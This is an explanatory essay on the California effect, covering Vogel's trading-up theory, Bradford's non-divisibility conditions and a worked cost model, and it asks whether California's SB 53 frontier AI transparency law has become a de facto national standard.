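# The California effect: when one large state's law becomes the national standard, and whether California's frontier AI law has done so

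## What the California effect is, and what would count as a national standard

The California effect is the movement of regulation towards the level of a large jurisdiction with strict rules. It is named after California because the state has often set tougher requirements than the federal government or other states, and some of those requirements have shaped what people buy in places that never adopted them. Scholars also use the term for relations between countries. When the strict jurisdiction is the European Union, they usually call it the Brussels effect, a name coined by the legal scholar Anu Bradford.

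American states can have this kind of influence because the US Constitution leaves each one a general power to legislate on health, safety and business conduct within its borders. A state can ban a chemical from toys or make firms disclose a data breach without federal permission. But Congress can displace state law on a subject, which is called preemption, and courts can strike down state rules that discriminate against trade from other states. Brannon and Kemp (2021), in *New York, California, and Cleaning Supplies*, link the growth of state rules on consumer and environmental protection to partisan gridlock in Congress, and describe California and New York as competing to be the de facto national regulator. Some spillover is probably unavoidable. Farber, in *Constitutional Restrictions on Regulation by American States*, writes that the policies of economically important jurisdictions inevitably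 have effects beyond their borders, beginning with the practices of outside firms that want to do business there.

California is the largest market of any state. The U.S. Census Bureau put its population at 39.4 million in July 2025, or about 11.5% of the country's 341.8 million. It produced $4.25 trillion in 2025, or 13.8% of the US economy, according to the Office of the Governor of California in *California's economy leads again, grows another 5% in 2025* (2026). Texas and New York come next, at 9% and 8%, according to *California's Economy*, a fact sheet from the Public Policy Institute of California. Retail spending may be a better measure for companies that sell to households, and California's share of it was 11.6% in 2022. A manufacturer that stops selling in California rather than meet the state's requirements therefore gives up roughly one in nine American customers.

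California also has many of the companies that produce artificial intelligence. According to *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), from the Office of the Governor of California, 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are based there. The state's authority over companies located there is different from the leverage it has through its market. A company can escape that authority by moving its offices out of the state, but it can't escape the market leverage that way, because its California customers would still be there.

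### Where the term came from

David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the term "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. He was arguing against the common fear that free trade would lead to a "race to the bottom", in which governments competing for investment would keep weakening their protections for workers, consumers and the environment.

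That fear had an American model, the Delaware effect. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan 2002) explains how it worked. A business could incorporate in any state and operate in all the others. Charters brought in revenue, so states competed for them by relaxing their corporate governance rules. Delaware won by offering the rules managers liked best, and other states could not be much stricter without losing charters. Writers later applied the name to any loosening of rules to attract or keep business, such as when a state tolerates pollution in the hope of gaining a factory.

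Vogel's counterexample was car exhaust standards. In a passage Josephson quotes in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, Vogel describes how federal law in 1970 let California set stricter standards than the rest of the country. In 1990 Congress raised the national standards to California's level and still let California go further. Four years later, twelve eastern states asked the federal government to let them adopt California's newer standards. Vogel thought strict standards could spread between trading nations in the same way, under conditions including that the market with the strict rule is large enough and that the rule concerns the product itself.

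At every step of the car story, a government changed its law. Vogel and Kagan's definition of the effect also involves a change in law. In their account, exporters first adjust to a strict foreign market and then want the same rule at home, because a single standard lets them produce at larger scale and may handicap rivals who have not adjusted. The exporters' own country then passes a new statute. Much of the recent talk about California describes a different process, in which no other government passes a law.

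### Copying and de facto standards

Copying occurs when another legislature enacts the same or a similar rule. Lawyers call this de jure diffusion because the rule spreads as law. A de facto national standard is a rule that companies follow across the country even though only one state requires it. People in Ohio then get the product that California's legislature prescribed, although nobody in Ohio voted for the rule and no Ohio official can enforce it.

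Josephson illustrates a de facto standard with the warning label that tells buyers a product contains chemicals "known to the State of California" to cause cancer or birth defects. The labels stem from Proposition 65, which California's voters passed in 1986. A national manufacturer could respond by leaving the state, labelling only the goods bound for it, or labelling everything. Leaving would sacrifice too many sales. Separate labelling requires a second production line or a forecast of how much stock will end up in California, with penalties for guessing wrong. Many firms found it simpler to label everything, so the warning appears in shops thousands of miles from California.

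Copying and de facto compliance can reinforce each other. A company that already follows California's rule everywhere loses little if other states enact it, and may lobby for them to do so. But a state can also copy a rule that companies had followed only in California, and companies can follow a rule nationwide for decades without any other state copying it. Anyone can identify copying by comparing the wording of state laws. De facto compliance is visible only in what companies do, and it becomes very hard to detect once other states have copied the rule, because a company that complies in New York may be obeying New York's own law.

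### SB 53 and the claim about it

The test case is Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and its main requirements have applied since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The Act essentially requires developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. AGORA's database copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the weightier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.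 Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The list may change because the state must review these definitions every year. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

People began to describe SB 53 as a national rule almost at once, but they meant different things. The governor's office called it a model for the nation to follow, hoping that others would copy it. Some copying has happened. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of a later New York statute, places its duties on the same category of company under the same name. A Brookings commentary makes the de facto claim that the law "effectively establishes a national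 compliance standard", because most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states. Wharton's *SB 53*, a commentary by Jon Iwry of the business school's Accountable AI Lab, uses the phrase "California effect" and combines the two ideas, moving from car and privacy rules that became national benchmarks to the prospect that other states will borrow California's definitions.

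It is still an open question whether SB 53 has had a de facto California effect, in which AI companies follow the law throughout the country because of California. The Brookings commentary presents this as likely, but without evidence yet of what companies had done. Whether New York has enacted a similar law is a matter of record.

Before SB 53 existed, Josephson estimated the chances that different kinds of AI rule would spread de facto. He gave about 20% to a rule that applies once training passes a certain amount of computation, and about 80% to a risk-based rule like the one the European Union was then drafting. SB 53 has elements of both, so theory does not settle in advance whether it will spread. A computing threshold determines whom it covers, and its duties concern risk assessment. One reason Josephson gave for the low figure was that the public seemed to have little appetite for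 regulating large models, which is no longer true, at least in California. The other was that a company could split off a less-trained version of a model and treat the two versions differently, which is still possible in principle.

### Three tests

The claim that SB 53 has become a de facto national standard is about both how AI developers behave and what causes them to behave that way. It holds only if all of the following are true.

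1. Companies do outside California what the law requires there.
2. They would not have done so without the law.
3. No other law or earlier promise explains what they do.

To make the tests easier to apply, suppose California requires every electric kettle sold in the state from next January to switch off automatically when it boils dry.

Suppose California requires kettles to have a cut-off switch. To test whether the rule has changed manufacturers' conduct nationwide, we can check whether kettles sold in Ohio have the switch too. If none do, manufacturers are making a separate version for California, and the rule's effect stops at the state line, however large California's market is. If all do, the result is consistent with the rule having become a national standard but doesn't prove it. If only two of seven manufacturers fit the switch everywhere, California has changed what those two companies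 do but hasn't set a national standard.

Even if every Ohio kettle has the switch, manufacturers may have begun fitting it five years before the law because kettles that caught fire were bad for business. The kettles would then be the same if California had never acted, and the claim would fail the second test. The law could still matter in two ways. It might make a straggler fit the switch for the first time, or it might stop a manufacturer from dropping the switch when the price of parts goes up. The first effect is easy to spot, but the second is not, because the manufacturer never drops the switch and one would have to look for signs that it had wanted to.

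Now suppose instead that the switch first appears in Ohio in the month California's law takes effect. The cause could be California's law, but the timing fits equally well with a European safety rule that began that month, or a promise the manufacturers had made to a chain of shops. If California alone also requires a red warning light, and the Ohio kettles have one, then the European rule and the promise to the shops cannot explain the light.

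The second and third tests overlap, since a manufacturer bound by European law would also have acted without California. They are worth keeping separate because one requires records of what the company did before the law, and the other requires records of what else it was obliged to do.

Each test is harder to apply to SB 53 than to a product such as a kettle. A kettle is in one state at a time, but a safety document on a company's website can be read in all of them. A company with a duty to publish therefore passes the test of conduct almost automatically, which tells us little about whether it chose to extend anything to other states. The second test is complicated by the statute's findings, in which the legislature declared that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing safety frameworks, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough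 detail. Lawfare likewise describes the duties as formalising what a few developers, such as Anthropic, already did. Rival explanations include the European Union's AI Act, which also covers large general-purpose models, and the companies' own safety promises. No other state's frontier AI law can explain what the companies did in 2026, because California's was the only one in force that year.

### What the evidence can show

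No single kind of evidence is enough for all three tests. Histories of earlier Californian rules can show the order of events and sometimes the reasons companies gave, which helps establish cause. But these histories suffer from selection bias, because people tend to write about the rules that spread beyond California.

Statistical studies get round this by comparing many jurisdictions at once, and their results are less dramatic than the car story suggests. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, examined what the states' pollution controls cost between 1977 and 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". Perkins and Neumayer's *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (2012) reports evidence consistent with trading up in car emission standards among developing countries that export cars and parts to stricter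 markets. Both studies are about copying by governments, so a company that applied California's rule everywhere would not appear in their data as a change of policy.

Measurements of websites provide the most direct evidence of how companies behave. A researcher can check whether a company offers visitors from other states the protections that California's law gives Californians, though a single measurement cannot show why the company behaves as it does. The wording of a statute shows which duties a company could confine to one state if it wished. For AI developers, the best evidence is a comparison of what they published and promised before January 2026 with what they did afterwards, taking into account the other laws that bound them. Other states' bills show who has copied California, and court rulings show how far one state may go in regulating conduct that reaches beyond its borders.

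## How trade leads governments to adopt stricter rules: Vogel's theory

Vogel's theory explains how strict rules in a place where a government's companies sell might lead that government to tighten its own. In this account, the pressure comes mainly from exporters. Selling in a strict foreign market changes how they make their goods, which changes what they want from their own legislature.

### From an export market to a law at home

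The sequence begins when a large, wealthy market adopts a strict product standard and shuts out goods that fail it. Foreign manufacturers redesign their goods to keep selling there. Consumer and environmental groups in the manufacturers' own country then ask for the same protection. According to Vogel, as quoted in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire, 1996), exporters are "now more willing to support" the demand because the goods they sell in greener markets already comply. The government then finds it much easier to act because the country's most successful firms favour the rule, or at least no longer oppose it.

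An exporter may want a strict law at home even though it could sell the stricter version there without one. Suppose a carmaker has designed a clean engine for export. The cleaner parts cost $300 per car, and the company would save $100 per car by building one version instead of two. If it sold only clean cars at home, each would cost $200 more to make, while rivals that had never exported would have no added costs. So it keeps building the dirty version for domestic buyers. A law would still raise its costs by $200 per car, but its rivals would have to pay the full $300 and design a clean engine as well, so the exporter may prefer the law. If building one version had saved $400 per car, the company would have switched without a law, which is the cost argument that later writers made.

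According to Vogel and Kagan, the political scientist Miles Kahler pointed out that this reasoning holds only if the extra production cost of a strict rule at home does not outweigh what a company gains from working to similar standards everywhere. He thought environmental rules might meet that condition and that taxes probably would not.

Swire describes a demonstration effect that Vogel emphasised less. Manufacturers often oppose a new standard by arguing that nobody can meet it at a reasonable price. Once they have met it in one jurisdiction, legislators elsewhere have little reason to believe that argument. This effect can help a standard spread even where exporters do not want it.

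Vogel thought trade would lead governments to adopt stricter rules only if there was a coalition of producers and public-interest groups, a large and rich market with a preference for strict rules, and institutions that could turn one jurisdiction's standard into a common one.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle called this kind of coalition "Baptists and bootleggers", after the politics of alcohol in the American South. Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans closed the legal shops for a day. In environmental politics, the Baptists are the campaigners and the bootleggers are firms that expect a rule to hurt their competitors more than themselves. Vogel devotes a chapter of *Trading Up* to the American examples.

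Such coalitions can form in both the importing and the exporting country. In the importing country, domestic producers may favour a strict standard because they can meet it more easily than foreign firms. In the exporting country, firms that already meet the standard may favour it because their local rivals do not. Vogel and Kagan argue that global markets make these alliances more common, since a firm without foreign competitors has less to gain from a rule that burdens foreigners.

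Given the bootleggers' motives, a rule may do more for local producers than for the environment. Vogel (1998), in *Social Regulations As Trade Barriers*, acknowledged that some American health, safety and environmental rules burdened foreign firms disproportionately, but added that a heavy burden on importers does not by itself make a rule protectionist. Swire describes him as agnostic about whether the resulting standards are desirable. Consumers pay more for products that meet the stricter standard, and whether the benefits justify the extra expense depends on the rule.

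### A market that is large, rich and strict

Market size matters because an exporter loses more by staying out of a market that is large relative to its others. For example, Hoberg, Banting and Simeon, whose work Vogel and Kagan summarise, found that Canada had repeatedly tightened its car emission standards in response to changes in California and in US federal policy. European customers' demands for chlorine-free paper also encouraged Canadian mills to install expensive pollution controls. Hoberg thought Canada was lucky in its customers, and that the pressure would have been quite different if 80% of its exports had gone to Mexico instead of the roughly 3% that did at the time.

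Wealth also matters, because richer populations tend to want stricter environmental and consumer protection. The markets most important to exporters are therefore often the strict ones. Kahler noticed that this does not hold for every subject. In finance and telecommunications, a rich country may prefer looser rules, partly because its own firms have lobbied for them, and its market power could then spread those rules to other countries.

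Even a large market loses influence if buyers can avoid its rule. Swire notes that a state's standard covers fewer of the goods its residents use if they can shop across the border. He considers New York weaker than its size suggests because so many of its people live near another state. He also imagines California requiring double hulls on oil tankers before federal law did. Shippers could have landed their oil in another state, so California would have had little influence over tanker design.

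The most important restriction on Vogel's theory is that it applies to rules about products, not rules about how they are made. An importing country can inspect a car's exhaust, but it can't tell from a steel beam whether the furnace that made it was clean. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf gave the steel example and added that a car is the same whether or not the workers who built it had paid sick leave. Producers therefore have no reason to adopt a foreign rule about production methods to keep their customers. Swire concluded that Vogel's account leaves out most environmental law, including limits on factory pollution and the protection of forests and wetlands.

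SB 53 is more like a furnace rule than an exhaust rule in this respect, because its main duties concern how a developer assesses risk and what it publishes about its assessments. Two AI models could behave identically even if only one of their developers had assessed the risks.

Vogel and Kagan accept the distinction but think the coalition can sometimes overcome it. American companies with plants in strict states have often pressed for federal pollution limits that would impose the same costs on competitors in lax states. They lobbied because of where their factories were, and would have had the same reason even without exports. Vogel and Kagan leave open how often this reason outweighs the usual business preference for weaker rules.

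### Institutions that can make one standard common

Market pressure can make a government more willing to change its law, but someone still has to write the common standard and get it adopted. Congress did this for cars in the United States in 1990. In Europe, the European Economic Community (EEC) and later the European Union were responsible for this.

Jonathan Golub's research, which Vogel and Kagan discuss, shows how much the result depended on European institutions. Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark adopted strict product standards that made it hard for other members to sell to them. These rules threatened the common market, so the Community often set a shared standard close to theirs. For production rules, such as limits on factory emissions, it tended to settle on what most members already did. Germany could not keep out its neighbours' goods for being made in dirty factories, so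 it had little bargaining power.

Cooperation is also easier on some subjects than on others. Genschel and Plümper compared a proposed European tax on interest payments with rules on how much capital banks must hold. A few countries could benefit from strict banking standards even if others did not adopt them, and the advantages of joining grew as more countries joined. The tax made sense only if many countries took part, and a country that stayed out suffered no disadvantage. Governments agreed on the banking rules, but the European Community failed to agree on the tax.

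### The European car standards in detail

Car exhaust rules were the leading example of trading up in both Europe and the United States. Ballor (2023), in *Liberal Environmentalism*, reconstructs the negotiations over Europe's rules from the archives of the European institutions. Her account confirms much of the theory, but business support was more divided than a short summary would suggest.

A 1970 American law required carmakers to cut the main pollutants in car exhaust by 90% by the middle of the decade. After repeated delays, the full limits, which Europeans called "US83", took effect in 1983. Most manufacturers met them with a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. The German government then moved quickly to align its policy with that of the United States, its carmakers' largest overseas market. It announced plans to make converters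 compulsory by 1986 and urged the rest of the EEC to follow.

Part of German industry behaved as Vogel's theory predicts. Export-oriented carmakers had pressed the government to align its rules with America's, and BMW and Daimler-Benz welcomed strict standards. Volkswagen had begun fitting catalytic converters to its latest models, and the parts supplier Bosch was ready to produce them in quantity. Green parties were gaining ground at the same time, so the coalition included environmentalists as well as businesses. But the German car industry's association rejected the proposal at once because converters were expensive, especially relative to the price of a small car. Manufacturers also lobbied for financial incentives to persuade customers to buy the cleaner models.

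Opposition was stronger elsewhere. French and Italian companies made small, cheap cars, so a converter would raise their costs by a larger percentage. British firms had invested in "lean-burn" engines, which used less fuel but met only weaker emission limits. Ford and General Motors fit the theory least well. Their European subsidiaries were already prepared to meet American standards, yet they sided with the British because of their interests in European production and sales. A company that can meet a strict standard abroad can still oppose it at home, because it would have to pay for a converter on every additional car.

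In 1985 the member governments agreed on a compromise. Large cars would have to meet the EEC's version of the American standard from 1989, medium-sized cars would have more time, and the final limits for small cars would be decided later. Denmark, which had no car industry to protect, thought this too weak and vetoed it. Ministers passed the deal only in December 1987, after the Single European Act had introduced majority voting, so one country could no longer block it.

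By then, most members of the European carmakers' lobby were willing to accept stricter limits in return for guaranteed access to larger markets, although Peugeot, which had invested in lean-burn technology, continued to resist. Sweden, Switzerland and Austria had meanwhile adopted the American standard, and environmental issues were prominent in the 1989 European elections. In July 1989 the EEC made US83 compulsory for all cars from 1992.

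Ballor concludes that foreign competition and the desire for a single market drove this agreement more than environmental principle did. That supports Vogel's view that trade can raise standards. It also suggests that much of the industry cared more about having one rule than about how strict it was. Companies with that preference might have accepted a weaker common standard just as readily if political pressure had favored one. Majority voting, green voters and the earlier American law helped determine which standard they got.

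### When Europe's rules moved North America, and when they did not

Sebastiaan Princen tested Vogel's theory on disputes between Europe and North America, where no common legislature could settle them. In his account, which Vogel and Kagan summarise, before a standard spreads the importing country must decide to refuse goods that fall short of it, and the exporting country must then decide to raise its own standard. Trade law can prevent this by forbidding the refusal. Otherwise, much depends on the relative size of the two markets and on whether public-interest groups in both countries want similar rules and have the political strength to get them.

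Princen compared two European bans, one on fur from animals caught in leg-hold traps and one on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. Europe used the fur ban to get stricter policies in North America, though it influenced Canada more than the United States. The beef ban had no such result, and the United States kept its rules even though it lost an important export market.

In a later essay on genetically modified food, Princen added the cost of changing the rule to his explanation. Stricter trapping policy was fairly cheap for the United States. Meeting Europe's standards for beef or genetically modified food would have been expensive, and the United States did not adopt them.

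A large market is not enough on its own, since the same large market had different results in these disputes. We can't tell from them which of the other differences was decisive. Cost could explain all three results, but three cases are too few to rule out other explanations, and Vogel and Kagan note that Princen's comparison of fur and beef could not determine how much each factor mattered.

The fur case also complicates the rule that only product standards spread to other places. The type of trap is part of how a pelt is produced, and the finished coat may look the same whichever trap was used. Europe could still exert pressure because it was prepared to refuse fur based on how the animals were caught. Trade law partly determines whether a market can exclude goods because of how they were made, so the boundary between product and process rules may be less fixed than the steel example suggests.

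### Whether Vogel thought companies would change on their own

All these examples concern what governments did, and the legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter argues in *Cost-Based California Effects* that Vogel's original book does too. On his reading, Vogel describes companies lobbying for California's rules elsewhere, which shifted the politics in favour of regulation. Vogel does not suggest, according to Frankenreiter, that the rules led manufacturers to change the cars they sold in states without similar rules.

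Vogel's wording supports this reading. In the passage Swire quotes, campaigners in the exporting country are still demanding the stricter standard for goods sold at home, which they would not need to do if the exporters had already applied it there. Vogel and Kagan also say that a new domestic law lets exporters achieve better economies of scale "by producing more similar products", which implies that they had been making different ones until then.

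Vogel and Kagan list some multinational companies' practice of following one standard everywhere among the informal ways strict rules can spread. They reserve the term "California effect" for market forces that lead to stricter rules among trading partners. The evidence they cite on company practice is mixed. David Wheeler, who worked with the World Bank, reported that large multinationals generally kept to rich-country standards when operating in developing countries. A Tufts University study found that American companies' plants in developing countries in many cases protected the environment less than their plants at home.

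Vogel later put more emphasis on company behaviour. In a 2013 brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, he wrote that multinational firms, including American ones, were adopting European product standards for all their global marketing. This would make European rules de facto standards outside Europe. He also described progressive American states copying Europe by enacting similar rules.

Vogel's *California Greenin'* (2018) is a history of the state's environmental policy. Evans (2018), in *Book Review*, emphasises its attention to the state's administrative capacity. California created regulatory agencies, paid for research and tried out policies, and other jurisdictions came to respect the results. This respect and the size of California's market led them to adopt its standards. When they did, Californians worried less that they were paying for environmental benefits that others enjoyed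 for free. A strict rule may therefore last longer in the state that started it if others copy it. This explanation is still largely about governments, but it adds expertise to trade as a reason they adopt stricter rules.

Popular use of the term has moved further from the theory in Vogel's 1995 book. *The California Effect*, a newsletter article by his former research assistant on the book, credits him with the idea that California's standards "go national" because companies want access to its market.

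## Why a company might follow one state's rule everywhere: the cost argument

A company obeys California's rules in California so that it can keep selling there. It might also obey them in Ohio, where no law requires it to and compliance still costs money. The usual explanation is that treating the two states differently would cost even more. The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, whom Frankenreiter quotes, gave the example of General Motors. They said it builds cars to California's emission standard for the whole country because customising cars for one state is more expensive than building one kind for everybody.

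According to this argument, a rule spreads if companies find one version cheaper than two, even if no coalition of campaigners and exporters pushes for it and no other government changes its law. Otherwise, companies follow the rule only in the state that passed it.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford made the best-known version of the cost argument in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), to explain why companies around the world follow European Union rules that their own governments have not adopted. A shorter version of the article, *Exporting Standards* (2014), lists five conditions that a jurisdiction must meet before market forces alone will spread its rules.

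The first condition, as in Vogel's theory, is a large market. A company weighs the value of staying in that market against the cost of adapting. An EU directive on scrapped cars had little effect on American carmakers, which sold hardly any cars in Europe, but it influenced Japanese and Korean makers with many European customers. The second condition is regulatory capacity, meaning officials who can write workable rules and punish companies that break them, if necessary by barring them from the market.

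Third, the jurisdiction must prefer strict rules, because a company that already meets a stricter standard elsewhere usually doesn't have to change anything to meet a looser one. Fourth, the rule must apply to something that cannot easily move away, which Bradford calls an inelastic target. Consumers rarely emigrate to avoid a food safety rule, so companies that want to sell to them have to comply. Capital moves more easily. A tax on financial transactions might send trading to another country, and a shipping company can choose which country's flag its ships fly.

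These four conditions determine whether a jurisdiction can control what companies do in its own market. California meets them fairly well for most consumer goods, although its residents can shop in Nevada without going through customs. Whether companies then behave the same way elsewhere depends on the fifth condition, non-divisibility. It holds when a company cannot keep different standards in different markets, or when doing so would cost too much to be worthwhile. In a 2021 interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford said that this condition "does the most analytical work" in her theory. It explains why companies sometimes follow a single rule everywhere and sometimes take advantage of the differences between rules.

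### What makes a business hard to divide

Bradford distinguishes legal, technical and economic reasons for non-divisibility. Her example of a legal reason is General Electric's proposed $42 billion purchase of Honeywell. Both companies were American and American authorities had cleared the deal, but the EU prohibited it in 2001. The prohibition ended the deal everywhere, because two companies cannot merge in one market and remain separate in another.

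Technical non-divisibility means that a company has no practical way to separate its activities by place. Bradford thought Google was in this position because it had difficulty isolating the personal data it collected in Europe, and so changed its practices worldwide. She also cites the EU's requirement that airlines buy emission permits for the whole of any flight that lands in Europe. On a flight from San Francisco to London, only 9% of the emissions occur in EU airspace. An airline could in principle shorten the part that requires permits by stopping on an Atlantic island, but the obstacle would then be economic, because the longer journey would drive passengers to its competitors.

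When people talk about the California effect, they usually have in mind the economic kind, in which a company saves money by using a single production process. After the EU adopted REACH, its main regulation on chemicals, Dow Chemical announced that all its products would comply, wherever they were sold. Revlon, Unilever and L'Oréal reformulated their cosmetics, and Estée Lauder used one safety standard for 95% of its production.

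A farmer who grows genetically modified crops could plant approved varieties for Europe and others for the United States, but pollen drifts between fields, and the two harvests need separate equipment, storage and shipping containers. Some American farmers therefore grow only the varieties that Europe accepts.

Other businesses are easy to divide. An employer can pay different wages and offer different holidays in each country, and film distributors use region codes to sell DVDs on different terms around the world. Bradford counts car emissions as divisible because manufacturers use different technologies to meet different national standards. Goldsmith and Wu had assumed the opposite, so we can't predict from the industry alone whether a rule will spread.

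Divisibility can also change, because a strict rule gives companies a reason to invent ways of separating their markets, as Bradford notes. Frankenreiter argues that this has already happened online, where services can now identify most visitors' locations and adjust what they offer. Governments also mostly don't apply their laws to a service that takes suitable steps to keep their residents out. He therefore sees little reason to expect the effect to be more common online than in ordinary trade, and he found from his own measurements that most American services gave Europeans more privacy protection than they gave Americans.

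Bradford's account also covers some of the production rules that Vogel's theory mostly left out, because it depends on whether a producer can run two processes side by side rather than on what an importer can inspect. For example, a steelmaker with two furnaces can run separate processes more easily than a farmer with neighbouring fields.

### Which standard is the strictest

Frankenreiter isolates the part of this theory that concerns cost. His cost-based California effect has three elements:

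1. A company does business under the laws of more than one jurisdiction.
2. Some of those laws are stricter than others.
3. The cost of treating customers differently makes it rational for the company to apply the same standard to all of them.

The third element excludes companies that comply everywhere because the law requires it. Frankenreiter mentions merger control as a field in which EU law governs companies' worldwide operations. Bradford's Honeywell example therefore seems to fall outside his definition, since General Electric could not choose how far to extend the EU's decision.

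It is not always obvious which standard is the strictest, but it is when the rules are what Frankenreiter calls nested, meaning that any product that meets one rule automatically meets the other. If California limits a toy's lead content to 50 parts per million and Oregon limits it to 100, any toy that meets California's limit also meets Oregon's, but not the other way round. A company that wants a single version will therefore follow California's stricter rule.

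Now suppose California limits lead and Oregon limits how easily the toy catches fire. A toy could pass in one state and fail in the other, so a company that wants to sell the same toy in both has to meet both rules. Together, the rules form a stricter standard than either one alone, and neither legislature wrote it. Bradford similarly argues that companies that cannot separate their markets may end up following stricter standards than any one regulator required. California contributed to the combined standard, but calling it California's would be misleading.

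Rules can also be mutually exclusive. If California required a red warning label and Oregon banned red labels, no toy could be legal in both states. The company would have to make two versions or leave one of the markets, however much it would have saved by making a single version.

### The company's choice in numbers

Suppose a company sells Q motorcycles a year in the United States, a share s of them in California. California then requires a quieter exhaust, which adds c to the cost of each motorcycle. Making the quiet version for California and the old one for other states costs an extra F a year, for a second production line, separate parts and separate shipping. Before these costs, the company earns a profit of m on each motorcycle. Assume the price stays the same and nobody outside California will pay more for less noise.

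The company has three options:

- **Two versions.** It fits the exhaust only in California and pays to keep the versions apart, at a cost of csQ + F.
- **One version.** It fits the exhaust to every motorcycle, at a cost of cQ.
- **Leaving.** It stops selling in California and gives up a profit of msQ.

One version is cheaper than two only if cQ is less than csQ + F. Rearranging gives the condition

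F > c(1 − s)Q.

The right-hand side is the cost of fitting the exhaust to all the motorcycles sold outside California, where no law requires it. The company will do this only if maintaining two separate versions would cost more.

If the company sells a million motorcycles, 12% of them in California, and the exhaust costs $50 per motorcycle, the threshold for F is $50 × 0.88 × 1,000,000, or $44 million. The table shows what happens for different values of F and m.

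| Extra cost of two versions (F) | Profit per motorcycle (m) | Cost of two versions | Cost of one version | Profit lost by leaving | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $500 | $36 million | $50 million | $60 million | Two versions |
| $45 million | $500 | $51 million | $50 million | $60 million | One version |
| $45 million | $400 | $51 million | $50 million | $48 million | Leave California |

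California's share of sales is the same in every row. In the first row, the company follows California's rule only in California. In the second, making separate versions costs slightly too much, so the company sells the quiet motorcycles in Ohio too. In the third, the company would also prefer one version to two, but its California sales no longer earn enough to justify either option, so it stops selling there.

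Suppose that only 6% of the sales in the second row were in California. Leaving would then cost $30 million instead of $60 million, and the company would leave. But the threshold for making one version instead of two would rise only from $44 million to $47 million. Market size therefore mainly affects whether a company stays. Whether the rule spreads depends mostly on divisibility, though size matters more when a jurisdiction is very large. If half the motorcycles were sold in California, the threshold would fall to $25 million.

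Company size also matters. A rival that sells half as many motorcycles but would also pay $30 million to run two versions faces a threshold of only $22 million, so it would make one version where the larger company makes two. Frankenreiter predicts that, among companies that keep selling in the strict jurisdiction, smaller ones and those that make more of their sales there will be more likely to comply everywhere.

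### Duties that cost the same however much a company sells

Every motorcycle needs its own exhaust, but some duties cost the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a million. Suppose California instead requires each manufacturer to publish an annual report on how it tests for noise, and the report costs $2 million to prepare. The cost per motorcycle, c, is now zero, so the threshold c(1 − s)Q is also zero. The company has to pay the $2 million if it stays in California, and letting people in Ohio read the report adds no cost. Hiding it from them would cost at least the price of software that blocks visitors from other states. Frankenreiter notes in a footnote that fixed compliance costs do not make it more expensive to extend compliance to other places.

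The size of the state hardly matters for such a duty, as long as the profit from selling there exceeds the cost of the report. At a profit of $500 per motorcycle, a state with 1% of the company's sales would bring in $5 million a year, more than enough to justify a $2 million report. Such a state could in principle set a national publication rule as easily as California.

Other states may gain only a little from the report, though. People in Ohio can read how the company tests its motorcycles, but the report does not make the motorcycles quieter. If the law also required the company to do what it promised in the report, that duty would have its own cost per motorcycle and its own threshold. Anyone applying the formula to a law such as SB 53 therefore has to treat each duty separately.

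The threshold is zero only if readers' reactions cost the company nothing. A report that revealed poor testing might put off buyers in Ohio, which would give the company a reason to withhold it from them. The company probably couldn't do that for long, since anyone in California could pass the report on.

### When customers or reputation are the reason

Companies may also apply a strict rule everywhere because customers like the result. If buyers outside California would pay $20 more for a quiet motorcycle, extending the exhaust to them would cost a net $30 each instead of $50, and the threshold would fall from $44 million to $26.4 million. The company in the first row of the table would then make one version instead of two.

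If those buyers would pay $60 more, the company would profit from selling them the quiet version even if running two versions cost nothing. Frankenreiter suggests three reasons why it had not done so before California acted. Buyers may have been unable to tell good products from bad ones until a law set a standard. The law may have drawn their attention to a problem they had not thought about. Or it may have forced the company to pay for a new design that was not worth developing for the other states alone but was profitable to sell there once it existed. In each case the law still changed what the company sold in Ohio, but it did so through demand.

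Reputation can also lead a company to follow one rule everywhere. Bradford points out that some companies could divide their markets but want their brand to mean the same thing in all of them. Others do not want to tell customers outside Europe that their interests matter less than those of Europeans.

A uniform product looks the same from outside whether the company chose it because of cost, demand or reputation, but the reason matters. If cost is the reason, people in other states may pay more for a protection they did not want and their legislatures did not choose, whereas if demand is the reason, they are generally getting something they think is worth the price. Frankenreiter adds that a company can change its mind more easily if treating states differently costs it nothing. It might drop a standard it adopted for its reputation when public attention moves elsewhere, but it would have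 to spend money to undo one built into a factory.

### A forecast for AI

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung applied this reasoning to the EU's AI Act while it was still a proposal. In their model, as in the motorcycle example, a company first decides whether to stay in Europe and then whether to sell its European version elsewhere. They estimated that the EU made up at least 15% of the world market for AI, not much more than California's share of the American economy, and thought most large companies would stay.

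For the second decision, they asked how early in development a company would have to split, or "fork", its product to make a European version. If a rule requires different training data, the company may have to train a second model from scratch, which is expensive. If it can comply by adjusting a finished model or changing what users see, two versions may cost little more than one. Tesla did something similar with cars when it used a software update to reduce driver assistance features only in Europe. Early forking therefore corresponds to a high F.

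The cost per customer, c, also varies between duties. AI companies spend heavily on development and relatively little on each additional user, but the cost of complying with a law may not follow that pattern. Siegmann and Anderljung cited content moderation, for which Facebook reportedly employed between 15,000 and 35,000 people. A rule requiring human oversight of an AI system could also become more expensive as the number of users grew.

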